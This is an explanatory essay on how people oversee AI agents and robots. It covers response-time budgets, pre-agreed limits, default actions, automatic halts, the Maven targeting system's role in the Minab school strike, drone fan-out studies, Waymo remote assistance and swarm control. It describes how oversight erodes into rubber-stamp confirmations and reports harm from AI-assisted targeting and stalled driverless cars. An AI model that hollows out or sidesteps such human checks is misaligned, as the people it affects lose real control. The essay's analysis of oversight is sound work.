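time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until harm

Suppose an agent has put a search drone on course to hit a rescue helicopter in 30 seconds. The operator notices the warning after 5 seconds, then spends 20 seconds working out which drone it concerns and where the helicopter is heading, 8 choosing between climbing and landing, and 2 sending the command. The command goes out after 35 seconds, which is 5 seconds after the collision. If the agent had proposed an escape route and waited for approval, the approval would have come too late to prevent the collision.

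A clearer display might cut the time needed to understand the situation from 20 seconds to 10, for an average total response time of 25 seconds. If response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, the operator will still be too late about one time in four. A deployer therefore needs to know how long the slow responses take, as well as the typical ones.

The time available to decide matters most when the danger grows while the agent waits, or when the agent has already acted. A routine drug order can wait for a pharmacist's signature without harming the patient, but a fire spreads and converging aircraft get closer during any delay.

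### How quickly people take over

Researchers have measured takeover times most often in cars that drive themselves part of the time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control on a motorway when there was no emergency. The fastest took about 2 seconds and the slowest about 26. The median was about 4.5 seconds, or 6 when drivers had another task.

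In *Transition to manual* (2014), another simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control. A driver who takes the wheel within five seconds may therefore still be steering unsteadily half a minute later.

Professional pilots also need time. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River. The US National Transportation Safety Board later had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. They landed safely in 8 of 15 attempts when they turned towards an airport immediately after the bird strike. The Board considered an immediate turn unrealistic because a real crew first has to recognise what has happened and choose a course. In one further attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds to allow for that and crashed.

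People respond faster if a machine has already assessed the situation and chosen an action. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells the crew to climb or descend, and its designers assume that pilots will begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. That leaves the crew no time to check the advice, so the system works only if pilots have agreed beforehand to follow it.

These figures come from people who sat at the controls of one vehicle. When an agent calls a nurse away from another patient, she has to walk to a screen and read the record before she can decide anything. Her time limit should include the time it takes her to reach the screen.

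### Limits agreed in advance

When an emergency leaves no time to decide, people can set the agent's operating envelope beforehand. For the drone and the helicopter, a fire service could agree that any drone within 500 metres of a crewed aircraft descends at once. Setting the rule in advance gives the operator hours to consider it, consult the helicopter pilots and test it, instead of 30 seconds to approve a manoeuvre.

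The rule will fail if the people who wrote it did not foresee the situation, for instance if the helicopter is itself descending to land. It will also fail if the drone has the wrong position for the helicopter, because an agent can break the rule even when its data show that it is within its envelope. A deployer therefore has to decide how old the data may be before the permission lapses.

People also have to agree which instruction to follow when two conflict. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The airliner's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The cargo crew descended too, as their own system had told them to. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now make clear that crews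 must follow the system even if a controller contradicts it. The system's advice was better in this case because the two aircraft's systems coordinated with each other, while the controller did not know what they had advised.

Another way to set limits is to give the agent more authority over actions that someone can easily undo. An ambulance service might divide up its decisions like this:

| Action by a dispatch agent | Can someone undo it? | Who decides |
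|---|---|---|
| Moves a free ambulance closer to a busy area | Yes, by sending it back | The agent |
| Sends an ambulance to a new call | Yes, but it loses a few minutes | The agent, while the dispatcher can recall it |
| Diverts an ambulance from one patient to another | No, because the first patient can't regain the lost time | The dispatcher, before it happens |

The same action can belong to different tiers depending on the circumstances. Sending an ambulance is easy to undo when five others are free, but if it is the last one, a second patient may die before it returns. An agent that considers only the type of action would treat both cases alike. Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, as when an agent moves ten free ambulances to the city centre and leaves the suburbs with none.

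A more serious problem is that irreversible decisions are sometimes the most urgent. The tiers send them to a person because a mistake would be permanent, but the time budget may be too short for that person to answer.

### When nobody answers

An agent that asks for a decision needs a default action in case nobody responds. Usually the default is to do nothing or enter a safe state. The diverted ambulance, for example, would continue to its first patient. But waiting can also do harm. If a sepsis agent proposes an antibiotic while the physician is in surgery, withholding the drug for three hours may be more dangerous than giving it.

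The hospital could instead choose a default for each treatment. Blood tests would go ahead, an antibiotic would go ahead unless the record showed an allergy, and fluids would wait while the agent called a second clinician. Google's g-AMIE has a simpler default. The patient receives no diagnosis until a physician releases it, which suits only conditions that can wait.

Any default will apply most often when the staff are overloaded, because that's when requests go unanswered. A rule that the hospital intended for rare emergencies could then determine the outcome of most requests on a bad night. Recording how often the default takes effect would show the hospital whether staff are actually making the decisions.

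### Automatic halts

A halt stops an agent when a measured quantity crosses a limit, without anyone having to understand why. Stock exchanges have used such halts for decades and call them circuit breakers. In the US, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13 percent, and at 20 percent the market closes for the day.

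Some halts work much faster. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, an automatic safeguard in Chicago paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. No trader could have worked out the cause in that time, but the pause interrupted a chain of sales by computer programs, buyers returned, and the future's price stabilised and began to recover. The halt covered only that one market, and many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes.

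On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update made the trading firm Knight Capital's system send millions of unintended orders. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. By the Securities and Exchange Commission's account, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the orders began, staff had time to act but not enough to understand the problem, and they made it worse by removing the new software from the servers where it worked properly.

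A badly placed limit can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. After the market hit the first limit, many investors apparently rushed to sell before it hit the second. On 7 January the market was open for less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

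If an agent normally orders fluids four times an hour, a hospital could apply the same idea by stopping it at the tenth order within an hour. If a faulty laboratory feed triggered an order every two minutes, the agent would stop after about 20 minutes, leaving ten orders to check instead of a hundred. But the limit catches only an unusual rate of orders, so it would miss a single mistake that looks routine, or a fault that added one wrong order an hour. Someone also has to take over the work while the agent is stopped, which is easier on a stock exchange than on a ward.

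### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people. The strike resulted from one mistake that looked routine. Much of what is known about the cause comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

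The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The US military's record still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

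A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

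The site then went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff plan strikes. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes. Maven ranked the site among the recommended targets for the first day, and the proposal went to the people who review and approve strikes.

The reviewers usually include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, summarising the investigation, reports that confidence in the site's military status remained high throughout. More reviewers help only if they can find the error independently. If five reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing the school, all five would miss it about 3 percent of the time. If all five relied on the same record, the fifth would add almost nothing to the first one's check. The Washington Institute's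 *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. At Minab, analysts had little reason to question the recommendation unless they looked beyond the record.

Most of the people who might have looked further had lost their jobs. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that worked to reduce civilian harm, and the team at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the strikes, had shrunk from ten people to one. Commanders also chose not to involve the team in planning, so it did not review the Minab site. Such reviews were optional but had become routine. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme, begun in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether such a check would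 have raised doubts about the school.

Sources disagree on how many people died. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites a count of 156 by the general prosecutor in Minab: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 dead, according to UN and Iranian officials. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* gives 175, including 168 schoolgirls. The figure of 168 schoolgirls is hard to reconcile with the prosecutor's count, which is the most detailed and includes more boys than girls.

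### One target every 86 seconds

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That figure measures the pace of the strikes, not how long anyone had to check the school. The time for review depends on when it began and how many people took part. If 50 people had each spent eight hours on 1,000 targets, each target would have received an average of 24 minutes of review. With five people, the average would have been 2.4 minutes.

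Review probably began long before the strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets the US compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But according to The New Indian Express, the collapse of negotiations with Iran left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. None of the published accounts gives the number of reviewers or how long they spent on each target.

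Comparing old and new satellite images of 1,000 sites, at ten minutes per site, would take about 167 hours of work. Ten people could do that in roughly two working days, but one person would need about a month of eight-hour shifts. These figures are illustrative, but they show how cutting a team from ten to one can make a feasible check impossible. The check could also have been done before the final days, because the walls had been visible for years.

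### Over-reliance on AI or a human data failure?

According to the Los Angeles Times, investigators concluded that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven. The staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they did. In Lee and See's terms, they were mistaken about the system's purpose, and a good record of finding and organising targets would not have corrected that mistake. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

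Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed people instead. They said analysts had missed the changes in the images, and had either overlooked public information about the school, which an internet search could have found, or failed to add it to the targeting database. On this account, more AI might have prevented the strike, since software can check thousands of images for new walls without getting tired.

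The two accounts also differ over what the AI did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says that language models had a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites like this one. No published evidence shows that an AI system independently selected the school for attack.

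Both accounts can be largely true. The error began when people left the wrong label in the database, and misplaced reliance on Maven may help explain why nobody caught it. The outdated record is the best-supported cause, because satellite images confirm that the site had changed. The evidence for over-reliance comes from anonymous officials describing a report that nobody outside the government can read, but Palantir has an obvious interest in denying it. Albergotti's account appeared in March, months before those officials described the investigation.

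Minab also shows how an advance decision can fail. A target list, like an operating envelope, lets people do the slow work early. But if nobody rechecks the facts, a decision that was correct in 2012 can still be in force after a military building has become a school. A sensible rule would remove any target that nobody had verified against fresh evidence within, say, 90 days. A strike would then depend on somebody verifying the target, rather than going ahead unless somebody noticed a mistake and stopped it.

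### Review after the event

When a person can't intervene in time, a later review can still prevent the next error. After a US drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams. Since Minab, Palantir has given Maven new functions that recheck intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Centcom has also tightened its procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence.

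But the Kabul reforms lasted only until the next administration dismantled most of the teams, and outsiders can't judge the Minab reforms without seeing the findings they are based on. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, wrote that by 5 March an initial inquiry had found US forces probably responsible. In July, senators asked for the full findings within a week. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence. By October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections, though they said the investigation was ongoing.

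AhlulBayt News Agency's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), an Iranian outlet's summary of a Newsweek analysis, noted that the Pentagon had still not announced its findings on Minab by late November. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require it to hand over the report. The US also took until August 2026 to acknowledge killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

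Strikes can continue throughout such a delay. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule obliges the Pentagon to pause and commission an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would work like a stock market circuit breaker, except that deaths rather than share prices would trigger the pause for review. It would come too late for the first victims, and commanders would object that an enemy could use the pause. A narrower rule could stop strikes only on targets whose records came from the same database and were equally old, until someone had rechecked those records.

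### Maven in Somalia

If the military doesn't publish its reviews, outsiders can try to do their own. In November 2026, Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm in war, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Maven's early use. It relies on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that Maven's image-recognition software reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017. The study compares the US strikes Airwars recorded in the two years before that date with those in the two years after.

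Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths roughly tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Around 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore match the increase in strikes, and the other 19 match a higher death toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but that increase could be due to chance because the numbers are so small.

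Even a clear rise would not show that Maven caused it, because the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. In parts of the country, strikes no longer required near certainty that civilians would be unharmed, and lower-ranking officers could approve them. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes an April 2018 strike under the new rules, in which a task force mistook a woman and her four-year-old daughter for one man and killed them. The people watching the live video made that error, and the article doesn't mention Maven.

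The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes used AI, so the study can't compare strikes with and without it. The counts are contested, too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), the US command for Africa said the militant group al-Shabaab had used doctored footage and pressured residents into making false claims.

Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence of Maven reducing harm. The figures support that, but they are also compatible with Maven preventing some deaths while looser rules caused more. Palantir told Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. Comparing similar strikes under the same rules, with and without Maven, could test that claim, but only the military has the records.

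The study illustrates how a more accurate system can still do more harm in total. With 153 strikes instead of 64, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep the total at 25. A deployer that uses the time an agent saves to do more of the same work needs to watch the total number of errors as well as the error rate.

### Does speed save lives?

Defenders of fast systems may point out that delay can also be deadly. The F-16 fighter has an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The system rarely interferes with normal flying because it waits until almost the last moment at which a pilot could recover. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness and could not have approved the maneuver.

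The rule for when a check is worthwhile can include the harm caused by the delay. Suppose an agent dispatches ambulances to people in cardiac arrest, and each minute's delay lowers a patient's chance of survival by 8 percentage points. The agent picks the wrong vehicle in 2 percent of calls, which delays help by five minutes and lowers the chance of survival by 40 points. A dispatcher who takes one minute to check each choice catches 60 percent of these errors. Catching them raises the average chance of survival by 0.02 × 0.6 × 40, or about 0.5 points, but the delay for checking lowers it by 8. More people will survive if the agent sends the ambulance at once and the dispatcher checks the choice while it is on its way.

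Military planners make a similar argument. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a missile destroyed on the ground can't kill anyone later. This is a reason to launch the strikes close together, but it doesn't explain why the checks had to wait until the last few days when many of the targets had been on a list for years. Planners could also have postponed the doubtful cases. If they had set aside 50 of the 1,000 targets for another look, the other 95 percent would have gone ahead at full speed.

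Speeding up one stage may also leave the slowest stage just as slow. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. According to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), radar never detected the drone, and the soldiers had received an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier. A faster decision to shoot would not have saved them, because nobody had noticed the drone, though better detection might have.

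During a 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a survivor, Barakat, who said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software sped up detection of the vehicle but did not help with the slower task of establishing who was in it.

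It is also doubtful that speed served its military purpose in Iran. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former US official Steven Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. US forces had hit 13,000 targets within a month, yet the war was still going on nine months later. That makes the number of targets hit per day poor evidence of lives saved, but it doesn't prove that slower strikes would have worked better or killed fewer people.

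The case for letting an agent act without approval is strongest when the danger is easy to measure, a false alarm does little harm and waiting is deadly. The F-16 system meets all three conditions. A needless climb, for example, rarely hurts anyone. A strike on a fixed building meets none of them if people can check the building beforehand, because it may be hard to establish what the building is used for and nobody can undo the attack.

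## What changes when the agent moves robots, and how many can one person supervise?

The F-16's automatic system can take over safely because climbing is a good move available to it. Most robots have no single move that is safe in every situation, so it is harder to decide what a robot should do when nobody is in control.

An agent's mistakes can also harm people more directly when it controls a robot. A wrong drug order passes a pharmacist and a nurse before it reaches the patient, but a robot arm that swings the wrong way immediately hits anyone in its path. The operator often works at a distance, over a radio link that can lag or fail. If video arrives a quarter of a second late, a car travelling at 50 km/h is about 3.5 metres beyond where the screen shows it.

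A robot also has to estimate its position and surroundings from sensors, which rain, dust or tall buildings can make inaccurate, whereas a software agent can read the exact contents of an order. The preview in the Danish drone system could show the right destination while the drone was two metres closer to a wall than its receiver indicated.

### A safe state for each machine

What counts as a safe state depends on the machine and on what it is doing at the time.

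| Machine | Usual safe state | When that state does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Stops and holds its position with brakes | It has pinned somebody against a wall |
| Drone | Hovers, flies home or lands | The battery is almost empty, or there are people below |
| Driverless car | Pulls over and parks | It stops in a traffic lane and blocks an ambulance |
| Surgical robot | Holds still or withdraws its instruments | The patient moves against a still instrument, or a withdrawing one tears the tissue it is gripping |

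The factory arm is the easiest case because once it stops, it needs no further decisions unless somebody is trapped. A drone can't simply switch off its motors in flight, and hovering only postpones the landing until the battery runs down. A drone must know its location to fly home, so if it loses its satellite signal, it may have to land on the spot or hold its position until a pilot takes over.

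A stopped car protects its own passengers but may put other people at risk. In March 2026, a driverless taxi stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. According to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, the ambulance had to reverse and take another route. A guide robot that stops in a smoky corridor may also delay people, since two participants in the Georgia Tech evacuation experiment stood beside the robot waiting for instructions.

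### A robot that clips and cuts

In surgery, the safe state can change from one second to the next. A robot about to cut should withdraw, but one holding a bleeding artery closed should keep holding it.

SRT-H, a system that Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described in 2025, performs one phase of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting a duct and an artery. One AI model turns the camera images into plain-language instructions, and a second turns each instruction into instrument movements. A surgeon can therefore see the robot's next planned step as well as the camera picture, and can correct it by voice. If the instruction appears early enough, the surgeon can object before the scissors close. Stopping between two steps is also easier than stopping halfway through one, when a clip may be only partly closed.

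The robot completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders without human help. The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so the robot did not have to cope with breathing, and no patient could bleed if it stopped at a bad moment. Eight successes also don't rule out a high failure rate, because a robot that failed in one operation out of four would still have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To be 95 percent confident that it failed in fewer than one operation in 200, researchers would need about 600 operations without a failure. Until they have such evidence, a surgeon has to watch every step, so one surgeon can supervise only one robot at a time.

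### Fan-out

One person can supervise several robots at once only if each can work alone for a while. Robotics researchers Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and Jacob Crandall, who worked together at Brigham Young University, helped develop fan-out, a measure of how many robots one person can handle. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it before moving on.

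Suppose the neglect time is 90 seconds and the interaction time is 15 seconds. After dealing with the first robot, the operator has 90 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough to deal with six others. Counting the first robot, that makes seven:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 90 / 15 + 1 = 7

This assumes that the operator moves from one robot to the next without losing any time. In practice, a robot may stand idle while the operator notices its request, finishes with another robot and works out what has happened. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise drones, proposed with colleagues that the formula should include this waiting time. If each interaction involves 15 seconds of waiting, the answer falls to four:

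fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 90 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 4

Adding all the waiting this way is a rough correction, because an operator can deal with one robot while another waits. But it is closer to reality than the first formula, which works only if the robots need the operator one at a time. If all seven lose their satellite signal at once, the last one waits 90 seconds while the operator deals with the other six.

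Waiting builds up even without a common cause. Suppose the seven robots need help at random times, and the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts that about three in four requests will arrive while the operator is busy with another robot. The average wait is 24 seconds, and only about five of the seven robots are working at a typical moment. With four robots, about four in ten requests arrive while the operator is busy, and the average wait is 8 seconds.

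Neglect time also depends on conditions. If thick smoke cuts it from 90 seconds to 30, the first formula gives three robots per operator instead of seven. A fire service that based its staffing on neglect times measured in clear air would have too few operators in a smoky fire.

### Five, ten and fifteen drones

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a fan-out estimate with six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed. The pilots wore headsets showing a 3D miniature of a city centre, with the drones moving around its buildings. The drones inspected the buildings by themselves, but a pilot could reroute a drone or fly it manually. Meanwhile, the other drones continued their inspections, and any that had a serious problem held its position or returned home.

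When a drone in the simulator lost its satellite signal, its position in the miniature could be up to 3 metres wrong, so the pilots had to rely on its camera for precise flying.

From trial runs, the researchers estimated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds each time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a fan-out of 10.6. They don't need to add 1 to the result, because the 263 seconds run from one interaction to the next.

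Each pilot then flew three seven-minute missions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked about the drones and the progress of the inspection. They scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the inspection's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
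| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Awareness of the drones' status, which matters most for safety, fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones, although 10 was still within the estimated limit. This may be because pilots had too little time to spare. By the formula, a pilot with 10 drones would be busy with individual drones about 94 percent of the time, which leaves almost no time to keep track of the rest.

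Total output kept rising as awareness fell, so a company that looked only at the number of points inspected would choose 15 drones and might not notice the loss of awareness until two drones collided. The pilots may not be the only reason output per drone was lower with 15. The buildings had only 532 points to inspect, and the largest fleet covered about 90 percent of them, so some drones may have been running out of points to inspect.

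With five drones, the pilots improved routes and chose which buildings to finish first, but with 15, several mostly left the drones alone and reacted to alerts. One pilot said five would be comfortable, but "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator." Another avoided some of the trouble by placing route points before take-off, when nothing was urgent.

With six pilots, these averages are uncertain, and the small difference in awareness between 10 and 15 drones could easily be due to chance. Every mission used the same display, so the study can't show whether the miniature helped. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper limit and consider 5 to 10 drones more realistic. Even that range comes from short, planned inspections in a simulator, where crashes had no real consequences, so a search for survivors in a storm would probably need more pilots for the same number of drones.

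### Remote help for driverless taxis

Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis in the US, has a much higher ratio. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. The fleet has since passed 3,800 cars, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, which would mean about 54 cars per person if staffing had not changed. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the staff work in the Philippines.

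Such ratios are possible because the staff don't watch the cars. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a car sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, and a person usually answers within seconds. The car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime, often settles the question by itself, and can reject the advice. Staff do not steer, though a US-based team can make a stopped car creep forward at 3 km/h. Waymo told Congress in February that this had happened only in training.

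The ratio limits how often cars can request help. If each answer takes 30 seconds, one person working without rest can serve 43 cars only if each car requests help no more than about once every 21 minutes. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and all of them refused to disclose it, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how close the staff are to their limit on an ordinary day.

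A high ratio of cars to people is easier to sustain when the people share one queue of requests. If each person looked after a fixed group of cars and was busy 80 percent of the time, about eight requests in ten would have to wait. If 70 people share one queue and are equally busy, only about one request in 20 waits, because somebody is usually free. But the person who answers has probably not seen that car or street before, and so starts without situation awareness.

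A shared queue works as long as cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a person a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests caused a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

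In an invented example, 600 cars each send a confirmation request every 20 minutes, and each request takes one person 30 seconds to answer. That makes 30 requests a minute, and a staff of 70 can answer 140. If a blackout makes each car send a request every three minutes, 200 arrive each minute, and 60 cars are still waiting after the first minute. A staff that copes comfortably on most days can fall behind that quickly.

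Cars waiting for an answer stood still, some of them in intersections. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The company paused its service at 6 p.m. One member of the city's emergency staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo, and police had to help clear cars from at least four intersections. There were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Waymo's own count is not public, because its lawyer called it a trade secret when state regulators asked for it, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

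Waymo blames the backlog of requests, while CBS News reports that the mobile network also failed and cut cars off from the staff. Both may have happened. More staff would shorten a backlog but couldn't help a car with no connection. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with less delay, which reduces their need for both remote staff and a network connection. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Cummings, who worked out how waiting affects fan-out, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

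Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, draws the opposite lesson. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required one, and that less human interference would be safer. The blackout partly supports him, because the confirmation requests that Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small helped cause the jam. But a car that acts without confirmation has to judge the intersection correctly on its own. A sensible test of Waymo's change would be to cut the power and the network in a simulation and count how many cars block a road.

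Congestion can also strand the cars. In July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

Advice that arrives quickly can also be wrong. Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Markey's office also worries about delays in communication between cars and remote staff. Waymo's messages take an average of 150 milliseconds each way within the US and 250 to its overseas staff, and some research suggests that 300 milliseconds makes remote driving dangerous. Such delays matter more for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10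 miles per hour, than for advice that takes a person several seconds to give. Markey's office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make advice dangerous.

Staff who wait for a car to request help also can't correct an error the car doesn't detect. A car that misclassifies a closed lane as open, for example, may not send a request. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic.

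These failures don't show that the taxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, cites company figures covering more than 270 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. But crash counts don't include delays to fire trucks. They are also of little use for predicting what would happen in a blackout or an earthquake, when hundreds of cars may need help at once and the city most needs clear roads.

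### Objecting to a swarm

Drones in a swarm coordinate by following simple rules, so one person can direct dozens without dealing with each individually. This avoids the limit set by fan-out, but it can also weaken human oversight. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reviews research on such swarms in disasters and argues that operators may remain formally responsible while losing the practical means to interrupt, disagree or interpret the situation differently.

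The loss can happen gradually, through reasonable steps. A law requires human oversight, so the emergency service adds a prompt that the operator has to confirm. To save time, the display combines heat signals, maps and predictions into one score, so areas where the data conflict no longer stand out. The operator knows that the system logs each confirmation for later review. In the logs, a person approved every important decision, even where the operator could not easily see that the data conflicted.

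A firefighter might direct 40 drones over a flooded town. The swarm ranks areas by the body heat it detects, and a screen prompts her to confirm the next one. She suspects that people are sheltering in a cellar, where their heat wouldn't show, but she can only confirm the area or pause all 40 drones. She confirms because pausing would delay help for everyone else. If she could send two drones to the cellar while the other 38 carried on, she could check it with little delay to the rest of the search.

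Longo also discusses systems that take over more of the work when an operator's brain activity, heart rate or eye movements suggest overload. The FleetScape results are a reason to want such systems, since pilots with more drones knew less about them. But an operator may not understand why control has shifted, and may lose practice with the difficult cases that build judgement. A system that learned from typical operators may also misread people whose attention works differently, and employers might use the data for discipline. Longo therefore wants operators to be able to see why the level of autonomy changes and to overrule the change.

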